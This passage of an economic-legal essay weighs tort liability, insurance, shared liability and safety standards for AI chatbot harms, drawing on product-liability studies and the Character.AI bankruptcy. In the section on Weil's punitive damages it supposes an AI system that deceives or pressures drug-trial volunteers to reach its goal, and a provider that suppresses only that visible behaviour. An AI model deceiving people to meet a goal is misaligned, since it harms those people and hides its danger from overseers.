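This estimate depends on how much of the fall in sales was due to liability. All manufacturers faced rising liability at the same time, so Nelson and Drews had no comparison group like the aircraft that the 1994 law spared. But events after the law support part of their argument. Cessna resumed making small aircraft, and Piper returned to the market after bankruptcy.

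Downloadable language models without filters or monitoring are a rough equivalent of home-built aircraft. If liability made the main chatbots expensive or too ready to refuse requests, some users would switch to these models. A regulator judging the effect of liability would have to count harm from them too.

### When suppliers fear lawsuits

Medical implants provide the clearest evidence of liability discouraging innovation. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the joints and had far more money than Vitek. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. These suppliers earned only a small part of their revenue from implants, so a growing number stopped selling materials to implant makers.

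Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to test whether fear of liability had spread to other implants. After 1990, patents for these other implants fell by 36% relative to patents for non-implant devices. Patients' fear of implants might have explained the fall, so Galasso and Luo also compared American firms with foreign ones, which could buy materials elsewhere. The American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of the foreign firms.

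In 1998, Congress exempted materials suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered over the next four to five years. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices had cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. The estimate doesn't subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused, so it doesn't show that the lawsuits did more harm than good.

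They said the same thing could happen in AI, because many of its innovators are start-ups that a large claim would bankrupt. A provider might earn $1 million a year from small companies that build medical chatbots and decide the income isn't worth the risk of a $50 million lawsuit. It could then refuse to supply any of them, including the careful ones.

But DuPont sold a general-purpose material, like the motor in Andrew Ng's comparison, and left testing to the implant makers. A model provider can train and test its model for medical use, so an exemption like the 1998 one would suit a chip supplier better than a model provider.

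Liability can also encourage innovation by making customers want safer products. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who feared lawsuits presumably wanted devices that made mistakes less likely. If courts held deployers liable for a model's bad advice, deployers might pay providers for better guardrails.

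### When the manufacturer itself is sued

Lawsuits against device makers appear to delay new products without stopping research. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. In a device category where it was sued at some point, a company had a 37% chance of applying to sell a new device in a typical year without litigation. During mass litigation, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Applications from rivals selling the same kind of device fell about half as much. Applications for other kinds of device did not fall, and neither did patenting.

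The companies began to recover about two years after the litigation ended, but a typical case lasted seven years. They may have delayed new designs because a plaintiff can present a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. By contrast, OpenAI and Character.AI both announced new guardrails within days of being sued. Software is much quicker to change than an implant and needs no government approval.

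Devices introduced during and after litigation seemed safer. They had fewer reported injuries and deaths, which also made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Companies also filed more safety-related patents while the cases continued. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so fewer patients could explain some of the fall in injuries.

A company may also be sued when its products are in trouble for other reasons. To check for this, Galasso and Luo used a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reporting programme that kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of the agency's public database between 1999 and 2019. Companies with more public reports faced more litigation, but hidden reports had no such effect. When Galasso and Luo used this difference to isolate the effect of litigation, they again found a fall in new products. The link between public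 reports and litigation also suggests that requiring language model providers to publish incidents would strengthen liability, because lawyers would find cases they now miss.

### When government approval shields the manufacturer

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the US Supreme Court held in 2008, by eight votes to one, that a medical device maker is immune from certain state-law claims, including negligent design and strict liability, if its device has passed the FDA's premarket approval. Premarket approval is the agency's strictest review and requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over these devices then fell relative to litigation over high-risk devices that had passed a lighter review.

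Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that after device manufacturers gained immunity, approvals rose for high-risk kinds of device relative to low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which Gentry and McMichael thought was consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors. Neither study established whether the protected devices injured more people. More approvals could mean that patients gained useful treatments, that companies accepted more risk, or both. Chatbots don't go through a comparable approval review, so giving their providers the same immunity would remove liability without putting an equally strict check in its place.

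### Innovation without a change in the law

Companies sometimes improve safety after an accident even when liability rules stay the same. In October 2009, a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT scans, because staff had used the wrong settings. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that after the disclosure, patents for controlling radiation more than doubled relative to other patents for the same kinds of machine. Some companies added alerts, and some revived an old method of constructing images that needed much less radiation but was slower and gave poorer pictures. Hospitals also replaced CT scanners sooner.

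This supports the idea that publicity, as well as lawsuits, led to the new guardrails on chatbots. But hospitals are expert buyers and could measure the radiation dose, so a safer scanner probably won more customers than a safer chatbot would among teenagers.

In research with Michael Moore, the economist Viscusi found that companies' spending on research and development rose with their liability costs, but fell when those costs were very high relative to sales. Viscusi cautioned that cause and effect are hard to separate, because companies that develop new products may attract more claims.

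Viscusi also found signs that courts may be biased against new products. In one experiment, judges chose between marketing an old drug with a known one-in-100,000 risk of killing a patient and a new one with an estimated risk of one in 150,000 that could have been as high as one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% of the judges chose the old one, explaining that companies get less blame for well-known hazards. A provider might similarly hesitate to replace a familiar guardrail with a better but less familiar one.

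Juries may punish a company for studying its risks. Chrysler compared the cost of changing a minivan's door latch with the safety benefit and decided against the change, and a jury later awarded $250 million in punitive damages. In an experiment by Viscusi, mock jurors imposed punitive damages on a company even though it had analysed the risk in the same way as the government's car safety regulator. In the economic theory of liability, a provider is expected to compare levels of guardrail, as in the earlier example with four levels. But if it then chose the second strongest, the comparison would give a plaintiff's lawyer useful evidence.

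### When states limit damages

Many US states have passed limits on tort claims since the mid-1980s. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) compared accidental deaths, excluding road accidents, in states that did and did not adopt various limits. They estimated that the limits were associated with 24,000 fewer deaths between 1981 and 2000. Caps on damages for pain and grief were associated with fewer deaths, as were limits on product liability, but rules that let courts take account of the victim's own insurance were associated with more.

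Rubin and Shepherd suggested that lower liability could have made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, attracted more doctors or led potential victims to take more care, but they could not tell which mattered. Their figures also included many deaths for which nobody would be sued. Falls, poisonings and drownings made up about half of the total, so it is surprising that changes in tort law would have such a large effect. The consumer group Public Citizen dismissed a draft as "junk science" in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths Relies* (2005), but the group advocates for the right to sue.

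Rubin and Shepherd's own work on road accidents gives a better reason for caution. *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006) found that the limits states adopted over the same period were associated with about 7,500 more road deaths. Requiring stronger evidence for punitive damages was associated with fewer deaths off the road but more on it. Part of the difference may be real, since cheaper car insurance could make drivers less careful. But other differences between states that affect death rates can also produce results that change direction like this.

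Some reforms change who pays instead of how much victims receive. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who contributed to the harm, however little. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell after states limited this rule, and argued that potential injurers had become more careful. One possible reason is that a careless company could no longer rely on a richer defendant to pay its share. If so, a rule that always had victims collect from the model's provider could make deployers less careful.

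Viscusi compared states that allow punitive damages with states that don't and found no significant difference in a range of risks, including chemical accidents and deaths from medical errors. This is useful evidence about local risks but weak evidence about products sold nationwide. A carmaker that fears punitive damages in Texas will probably improve the cars it sells everywhere. Any study that compares chatbot injuries between states will have the same problem, because most providers offer the same model in every state.

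Hospitals are better suited to comparisons between states, because each one treats its patients under one state's law. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zabinski and Black studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Preventable errors and complications gradually became more common there than in states without new caps. These errors and complications included surgical instruments left inside patients and infections from tubes placed in veins. The study's main weaknesses are that it covers only five states and relies on hospital records, which can miss errors.

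Most other studies of medical malpractice have found little effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a 2020 review of 37 studies by Mello and colleagues, concluded that a greater risk of being sued was mostly not associated with better care. Fifteen of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics found no association. But most patients who die in hospital die of their illness, so total deaths could hide a modest change in preventable errors. Zabinski and Black's measure is closer to the harm that liability is meant to prevent. Researchers studying chatbots face the same choice of measure, because a state's total suicide rate would be a very insensitive test of a self-harm filter.

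### When the victims are strangers or the company can't pay

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Akey and Appel studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The decision changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others, because some lower courts had previously held parents liable more readily. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% compared with those of other plants. The increase seems to have come from spending less on pollution control, not just from producing more.

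The study measured emissions, not illness, and plants report their own emissions. It is still some of the best evidence that companies take less care when they expect to pay less. The result fits Polinsky and Shavell's exception for victims who aren't customers, although plants must also follow environmental regulations. It also suggests that liability for a dangerous AI product would be weaker if a company could put the product in a subsidiary with few assets.

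A small oil producer can avoid liability by going bankrupt and leaving the state to deal with its leaking wells. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring all producers to buy a bond, under which an insurer pays for cleanup if the producer doesn't. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared producers before and after this requirement. About 6% left the industry when it took effect, and most of these were small companies with poor environmental records. Among those that remained, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average. Environmental damage, including water contamination, fell sharply.

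The bond changed behaviour partly because insurers could refuse risky producers or charge them more. Insurers can inspect a well and know roughly what it costs to seal one. Judging the risk of a new language model is harder because they have few past claims from which to estimate what it might do. The Texas study therefore supports required insurance for harms that insurers can measure, but doesn't show whether it would work for unfamiliar ones.

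### Which of these conditions apply to chatbots

The conditions vary with the kind of harm:

| Harm | Who is the victim? | Could the victim have prevented it? | Could the company pay? | Is a safer design available? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty advice to an engineering firm | A customer, and sometimes the public | The firm could, by checking | Often | Partly, as models become more accurate |
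| Self-harm by a teenager | A user | Hardly | A large provider could | Yes, though its effect on deaths is unknown |
| Violence by a deluded user | A stranger | No | A large provider could | Yes, judging by OpenAI's tests |
| Fraud against pensioners | Strangers | Sometimes | A large provider could, if victims traced it | Only with filters that also block honest users |
| A catastrophic attack | Strangers | No | No | Yes for hosted models, much less for downloadable ones |

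The evidence best supports liability for violence by deluded users. The victims are strangers who can't protect themselves, as with pollution, and providers can make such violence less likely. Self-harm by teenagers is similar, except that the victims are users, so a provider also risks losing customers. Faulty professional advice is closest to the aircraft case, since a firm that bears part of the loss has more reason to check.

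Liability for fraud is hard to design because a provider that can't distinguish a swindler's message from an honest sales letter may respond by withdrawing from a whole line of business, as the suppliers of implant materials did. Courts could reduce that risk by making providers pay only when they failed to take a precaution that would have left most honest users unaffected, such as closing accounts that victims had already reported.

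A company's size also matters. A large provider could pay damages for a single death, but a start-up offering a companion chatbot might have as little to lose as a small oil producer.

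## What if the harm exceeds what the provider can pay?

A provider is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award against it, like the developer in Ramakrishnan's example, which has $5 billion. Some scholars would fix this with punitive damages, compulsory insurance or a rule that makes other providers share the cost, but all of these require estimating a risk that is very hard to measure.

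Suppose a provider worth $2 billion releases a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the provider can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year. A new safeguard would cost $20 million a year and halve the chance of harm. It would reduce society's expected loss by $50 million a year but the provider's by only $1 million, so the provider doesn't add it.

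The safeguard would be worth buying only if the provider had at least $40 billion to lose. A negligence rule would not change this, because escaping all liability would save the provider only $2 million.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can be unable to pay for much smaller harms than this. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which let it keep operating while a court supervised the sale of its assets. The company had between $50 million and $100 million in assets and had agreed earlier in the year to settle five lawsuits, including Megan Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. It had also signed settlements with minors in Colorado, which were awaiting a judge's approval at the end of July, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google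 settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026).

The lawsuits were probably not the main reason Character.AI failed. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company said its legal costs had contributed but its business was unsustainable even without them. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.

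By August 2026, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, $75 million in assets would last about nine months, even if it could turn all of them into cash. A provider in this position might be able to pay for an injury when it happens but have nothing left by the time of the judgment.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, brand and models in the auction with a bid of just over $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims Character.AI held. Both sales needed the court's approval, and Character.AI gave 7 and 8 December as the hearing dates in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion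 of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

By early December, nobody had reported how much of this money injured users and their families would receive. Lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the bankruptcy usually get paid first. People with injury claims, including those who have settled but not yet been paid, normally share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. If $20 million were left for $80 million of such claims, each person would get 25 cents for every dollar owed. The families might get more if the company had liability insurance, or if Google, which also signed the Colorado settlements, pays part of what they are owed.

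The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with old claims could then seek a share of the sale price but couldn't pursue the buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed before the auction, when it offered $10 million. The contract required the court to find that the buyer had no liability for users' earlier conversations and did not commit the buyer to any safety rules after the sale. The terms may have changed at the auction.

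Character.AI says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety standards and will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The buyer could still be sued over new injuries, which gives it a reason to keep the guardrails. But if it owns little besides the app, it may be nearly as judgment-proof as the company it replaces.

### Punitive damages for a warning

Weil would make providers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In one example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough willing volunteers, so it tricks or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The provider can afford to compensate them. But the accident reveals that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same tendency might do far more damage. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the larger risk the provider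 took.

In the example of the $2 billion provider, $98 million of the expected harm each year has no effect on its decisions. Suppose the flaw that could cause the catastrophe also has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a smaller accident that does $5 million of harm. If the court adds $980 million in punitive damages to each smaller accident, the provider expects to pay the missing $98 million a year. A safeguard that halves both risks now saves the provider about $50 million a year, so it spends the $20 million on the safeguard.

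This works only if smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If the smaller accident had a 1-in-100 chance each year, the punitive damages would have to be $9.8 billion, which the provider couldn't pay either. For a provider with $2 billion to lose, smaller accidents would have to happen on average at least once every 20 years or so.

The provider could also prevent the smaller accidents, which serve as warnings, without making a catastrophe less likely. For $5 million, it might train the model not to deceive volunteers in drug trials, but leave its tendency to deceive people elsewhere. This would save the provider an expected $98 million a year in punitive damages, making it far more profitable than the $20 million safeguard. But the chance of a catastrophe would still be 1 in 1,000, and everyone else would have less evidence of the danger.

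Weil proposes the heaviest punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also most reduce the catastrophic risk. If providers can cheaply prevent one kind of accident without removing the underlying danger, that kind should carry little or no punitive damages. This is the right principle, but to apply it, a court would have to know which failures share a cause inside the model. The provider would usually know more about this than the court, but even the provider might not know which failures are related.

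The court would also have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, and no record of past catastrophes could settle a disagreement about it. If one expert thinks the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 and another thinks it is 1 in 10,000, they would recommend awards of $980 million and $98 million for the same accident.

Existing law is another obstacle. A careful provider with a dangerous model might owe no punitive damages, since its conduct was neither malicious nor reckless. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also wrote that few awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The award in the example is 196 times the compensation. In an earlier case, the Court was willing to consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which would help Weil. But a court would have to extend that reasoning much further to cover a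 catastrophe that never came close to happening.

### Insurance that grows with the danger

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an insurer would have to wait. Unlike punitive damages, this rule doesn't depend on a smaller accident happening first.

If the provider in the example had to insure the whole $100 billion, its premium would be at least $100 million a year, plus the insurer's costs and profit. The safeguard would halve the expected claims, so an insurer that could verify the safeguard might reduce the premium by $50 million. The provider would then buy the safeguard. Boomhower's study of Texas oil producers found that required bonds reduced environmental damage, which is evidence that insurers can have this kind of influence.

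With only $10 billion of cover, the safeguard would reduce expected claims by $5 million a year, which is too little to justify spending $20 million on it. To justify that spending, the provider's cover and its own assets would have to add up to about $40 billion.

Insurance can also weaken deterrence if the premium doesn't depend on safety. A provider with full cover at a fixed price would save nothing by installing the safeguard, whereas an uninsured provider would save $1 million. A law requiring insurance could therefore make providers less careful if insurers couldn't judge a model's safeguards.

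An insurer might refuse to cover a model because it is dangerous or because nobody can estimate how dangerous it is. Weil's rule would stop the release in both cases. That may be sensible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it could also keep useful models off the market for years while insurers learned how to assess them. Someone would also have to decide which capabilities require $1 billion of cover and which require $100 billion. If a regulator made that decision, it would have to judge the model's danger before release, which supporters of liability hoped to avoid.

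### What insurers offer now

The insurance that Weil's rule needs does not yet exist on anything like this scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) reported that insurers had mostly not priced the risk from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. Trout works for a company that insures AI and would benefit from a larger market. The contributors include Weil and several people from insurers and AI companies, though they don't all endorse everything in it.

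Most of the risk is in what insurers call silent coverage. A business's insurance against lawsuits or hacking may neither include nor exclude AI, so the insurer may have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes even though it never considered them when it set the price. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

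Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. An exclusion makes the insurer's position clearer, but the client must then bear the loss or buy separate cover. Specialist AI policies have started to appear, though Trout and colleagues describe them as early and inconsistent. They think a business could buy cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers work together to collect data and set standards. Even that would be a small fraction of the $100 billion in the example.

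Insurers probably don't reward better guardrails with much lower premiums yet, because they can't discount a risk they haven't priced. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask clients about their safeguards, test their systems and use the results to set premiums. Insurers could use results such as FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to defeat each model's safeguards, though these would help only with deliberate misuse.

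Testing is necessary because insurers have few past claims to work from, and those soon go out of date. An insurer with five years of claims from simple customer-service chatbots would know little about an agent that can run a business account by itself.

Many AI systems could also fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1-in-100 chance every year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer will pay about $10 million in a typical year and can plan for it. If all the businesses use the same model and fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion at once. This danger is realistic because, according to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments of the underlying models.

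For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of a provider's model. That protects insurers but leaves deployers without cover for a serious fault they can't fix. A deployer would then have to recover the loss from the provider, which might be facing thousands of similar claims.

An insurer can reduce what it pays by making accidents rarer or by helping its clients win in court. Insurers may well hire lawyers before safety engineers, because they have long experience with lawyers and few people can judge whether a model's safeguards work. Lawyers and engineers may also disagree about whether a client should write down what went wrong, since a plaintiff could obtain the record. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers require a technical report before settling a major claim and choose AI specialists in advance to respond to incidents.

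Insurers have helped make other technologies safer. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Trout and colleagues also credit the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from malpractice claims, with leading to medical practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. This history makes insurance a promising response to common AI failures, such as an agent deleting a client's files. The history is less encouraging for catastrophes, because doctors and insurers learned from many similar accidents.

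### Making rivals share the bill

Ben Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) that if one leading developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the others would have to pay the rest. This would give each developer a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety. The scheme resembles the funds through which American insurance companies cover the obligations of an insurer that fails.

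If the $2 billion provider causes the $100 billion catastrophe, it pays what it has and its rivals owe the remaining $98 billion. A rival with a 30% share would owe $29.4 billion. If the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, that rival's expected loss from someone else's model is $29.4 million a year. The safeguard would halve that loss, saving the rival $14.7 million a year. It would save all the rivals together $49 million a year, so they could pay the $20 million for the safeguard themselves and still gain.

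No rival would gain enough to justify paying for it alone, so they would have to cooperate. Friedman expects them to agree on common safety practices, accept outside audits and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. They might also form a mutual insurance company, as many large American law firms have done, and charge riskier members more. He would exempt these agreements from competition law if necessary.

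Friedman answers the objection that companies might take more risks if others will pay for the damage. Under the simplest version, the responsible company has to use up its own money before anyone else contributes, so it has as much to lose as before. He accepts that the law might sometimes keep that company in business, for instance if it were close to a major advance in safety. Its rivals' payments could then be loans. He also argues that the problem already exists, because the public bears any loss that a bankrupt company can't cover and is in a poor position to supervise AI companies.

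This reply is convincing about who should bear the loss, but it leaves the careless provider with the same weak incentive as before. The provider still saves only $1 million by installing the safeguard, so the scheme depends on pressure from its rivals. Those rivals may not be able to see what it is doing, since companies protect the details of their models. They could also use a safety complaint to slow down a product that threatened their sales. An exemption from competition law would make such misuse harder to prevent.

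Another weakness of Friedman's proposed formula for dividing the bill is that it mostly reflects how big a company is. It uses easily measured factors such as computing power, the size of the company's models and its revenue from AI. A company that halved its risk with better filters would owe the same share as before, though it could reduce its share by selling less. The formula would need to include test results to reward better guardrails.

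Friedman also accepts that his scheme depends on ordinary liability law. If a court never finds the first company liable, perhaps because nobody can trace the attack to its model, its rivals owe nothing.

### Harms that no later payment can deter

A big enough catastrophe would bankrupt the whole industry, and if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Friedman compares Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Leading AI companies and their insurers might be able to pay for a disaster the size of Katrina. If they could raise $1 trillion between them, they would still pay only a sixteenth of the cost of one the size of the pandemic, so their incentive to prevent it would be far too small.

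Some losses would also go uncompensated even if the provider could pay for them. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. Most people who lost jobs or sales would have suffered only financial harm, which negligence law rarely compensates.

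Trout and colleagues suggest government support for the largest risks, possibly alongside a mutual insurer for developers and bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens. A government can ensure that victims receive something, but it deters providers only if it charges them according to their risk. If taxpayers cover the loss and the provider is charged nothing, it has no more reason to buy the safeguard than before.

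Weil's punitive damages could still have some effect on the largest risks, because a provider would pay them after a smaller accident. But they could not deter a catastrophe if no smaller accident came first. For instance, a model might give thousands of people harmless help with biology before it gave one of them a working method for spreading a deadly virus.

Damages also do little to deter a company that expects to fail. If a provider has three months of cash left and thinks a risky new feature might save it, a lawsuit two years later hardly matters. Character.AI did bar minors from open-ended chat while it was losing millions of dollars a month, so other pressures can still influence a company in trouble. But a provider that expects to fail before it has to pay, or that could never pay the full damages, will install an expensive safeguard only if it has another reason to, such as a safety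 mandate that applies before release.

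## Can guardrail standards and liability be used together?

Guardrail standards and liability can be used together, and economic theory generally favours doing so when lawsuits alone give companies too little reason to be careful, as is the case for many harms from language models. It is harder to decide how the law should treat a provider that met the standard but still hurt someone. A fairly modest standard may be enough if the provider can still be liable, but the quality of the standard matters much more if meeting it ends the provider's liability.

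### Four things that decide between courts and regulators

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

A provider usually knows its own model best, which favours liability. It has the chat logs, the test results and an idea of how many customers a stricter filter would annoy. But governments may know more about some dangers, such as which step in making a biological weapon a terrorist group can't manage without help. An official tester that attacks several companies' models can also see when one company's safeguards have fallen behind the others'.

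The next two considerations, whether the provider can pay for the harm and whether victims can trace it to the chatbot, depend on the kind of harm. A large provider could pay damages for a teenager's death, and the family can usually trace the death to the chatbot. The provider couldn't pay for a catastrophe, though, and victims of fraud often can't trace it to a chatbot.

The cost of enforcing guardrail standards depends on how many companies regulators must inspect. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, notes that courts judge a company's care only after harm occurs, whereas regulators ordinarily check companies even when no one has been hurt. If 2,000 deployers each needed a $50,000 inspection every year, inspections would cost $100 million a year, while ten lawsuits at $2 million each would cost $20 million. But so few companies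 train the most advanced models that inspecting all of them thoroughly might cost less than one large case.

Regulators can also compensate victims at lower cost than the courts can. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that the federal programme for people injured by vaccines delivers 85% of the money to victims, compared with about half in tort cases.

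Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this pattern, leaving typical accidents to the courts and regulating major hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, liability would suit cases where a language model gives an engineering firm bad advice, and regulation would suit cases where it helps someone with biological weapons. Self-harm by teenagers falls between the two, because families can usually trace the harm to the model but a small company may not be able to pay damages.

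### Why a standard can be lower when liability backs it up

Regulators often have to set one standard for companies whose risks differ. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows mathematically how liability can help. In the model, companies know their own risks but may not be sued or may be unable to pay damages, while the regulator knows only the range of risks.

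Suppose there are two providers, one offering a companion chatbot and the other a homework helper. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars:

| Guardrails | Cost | Companion: expected harm | Companion: total for society | Homework helper: expected harm | Homework helper: total for society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| Basic | 2 | 20 | 22 | 3 | 5 |
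| Strong | 6 | 10 | 16 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The companion should have strong guardrails and the homework helper basic ones, for a combined cost of 21. A regulator that has to treat them alike would require strong guardrails from both, raising the combined cost to 23.5.

Under strict liability alone, if 60% of the harm leads to payment, the companion's provider installs strong guardrails. The homework provider installs none, because it would pay 3.6 in damages without guardrails and a total of 3.8 with basic ones. The combined cost is 22.

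Using both methods gives the best result, lowering the total to 21. The regulator requires only basic guardrails, which corrects the homework provider's behavior. This lower standard is safe because liability leads the more dangerous company, the companion's provider, to exceed it.

This stops working if too much harm goes uncompensated. If providers pay for only 30% of the harm, the companion's provider also uses only basic guardrails. The regulator then has to require strong guardrails from every provider, and liability adds nothing.

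Shavell also considered companies that underestimate a risk. A standard can correct their mistake if the regulator has better information, which partly addresses van der Merwe and colleagues' worry about overconfident developers. But Shavell's model doesn't include deployers. Laufer and colleagues found that when a provider and a deployer share the safety work, a weak standard for the deployer alone can reduce safety.

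### When nobody knows what a court will demand

A provider facing a possible negligence claim has to guess how much care a court will require. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) argues that this uncertainty distorts a company's choice of how much care to take, and that a safety mandate can correct the distortion. An earlier version (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) shows that a company can take too much or too little care even if its guess about the court is right on average.

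Extra care prevents some accidents and makes a court more likely to excuse the company for the rest. If the company knows roughly what the court will demand, a little extra care greatly improves its chances of being excused, so it may take more care than is worthwhile. But if it has very little idea, extra care hardly changes those chances, and it may take too little.

In the earlier example of four guardrails, the strong guardrails cost 6, left 5 of expected harm and were best for society. Suppose the provider could also buy an enhanced version that costs 7.5 and leaves 4. The table shows its expected costs, with the chance that a court would find it negligent in brackets:

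| Guardrails | Fairly predictable court | Unpredictable court | Unpredictable court, with a rule requiring basic guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 11.5 (95%) | 7.5 (55%) | 12 (100%) |
| Strong | 8.5 (50%) | 8.5 (50%) | 10.5 (91%) |
| Enhanced | 7.7 (5%) | 9.3 (45%) | 10.8 (82%) |

If the court is fairly predictable, the provider buys the enhanced guardrails, which is slightly too much care, but if the court is unpredictable, the provider settles for basic guardrails and hopes for a lenient judgment.

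A rule requiring basic guardrails changes that calculation. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the provider then expects the court to demand more than the rule does. Before the rule, the provider saw a 55% chance that the court would demand more than basic guardrails and a 50% chance that it would demand more than strong ones. Because the provider no longer expects a more lenient standard, the chance that strong guardrails will fall short rises to 50 out of 55, or 91%. Strong guardrails are now the provider's cheapest choice, even though the rule requires only basic ones.

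Kolstad and colleagues concluded that a rule used alongside negligence should generally demand less than the ideal level of care, since fear of liability makes up the difference. They also found that a rule makes matters worse if companies are already too careful. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the proof in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*.

The 1987 version gave genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little uncertainty. Chatbots are currently closer to genetic engineering, since no American jury has decided what care a provider owes a suicidal user. A modest mandate should therefore help, provided courts remain free to demand more care than it requires.

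### One death under four rules

Suppose an official standard requires self-harm filters, and an inspector has certified the filters on the chatbot that the fifteen-year-old used. The provider's own tests had shown that these filters often missed danger that built up over several weeks. The provider had considered monitoring accounts for such danger, which the standard did not require, and decided against it. The boy dies after forty nights of conversation, and his parents sue.

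Under the first rule, breaking the standard proves fault, but meeting it gives the provider no legal protection. Most American courts already apply this rule to safety statutes, and the EU's new directive has a similar presumption. If the provider had switched the filters off, the parents would only have to prove causation and their loss. Since the filters were working, the parents have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way, using the provider's tests.

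The second rule treats compliance as evidence of care. The jury hears about the certificate but can still decide that a careful provider would have monitored the account. American courts usually combine this rule with the first. According to the Mackinac Center's *The Use of Independent Standards*, these courts have long been reluctant to treat compliance as a complete defence, apparently because a protected manufacturer would have less reason to improve further.

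Under the third rule, compliance creates a rebuttable presumption, which means the court assumes that the provider was careful unless the parents prove otherwise. The internal tests might be enough to prove it, but the parents would have to obtain them first. If the judge dismissed the case before discovery, the parents might never learn that the tests existed.

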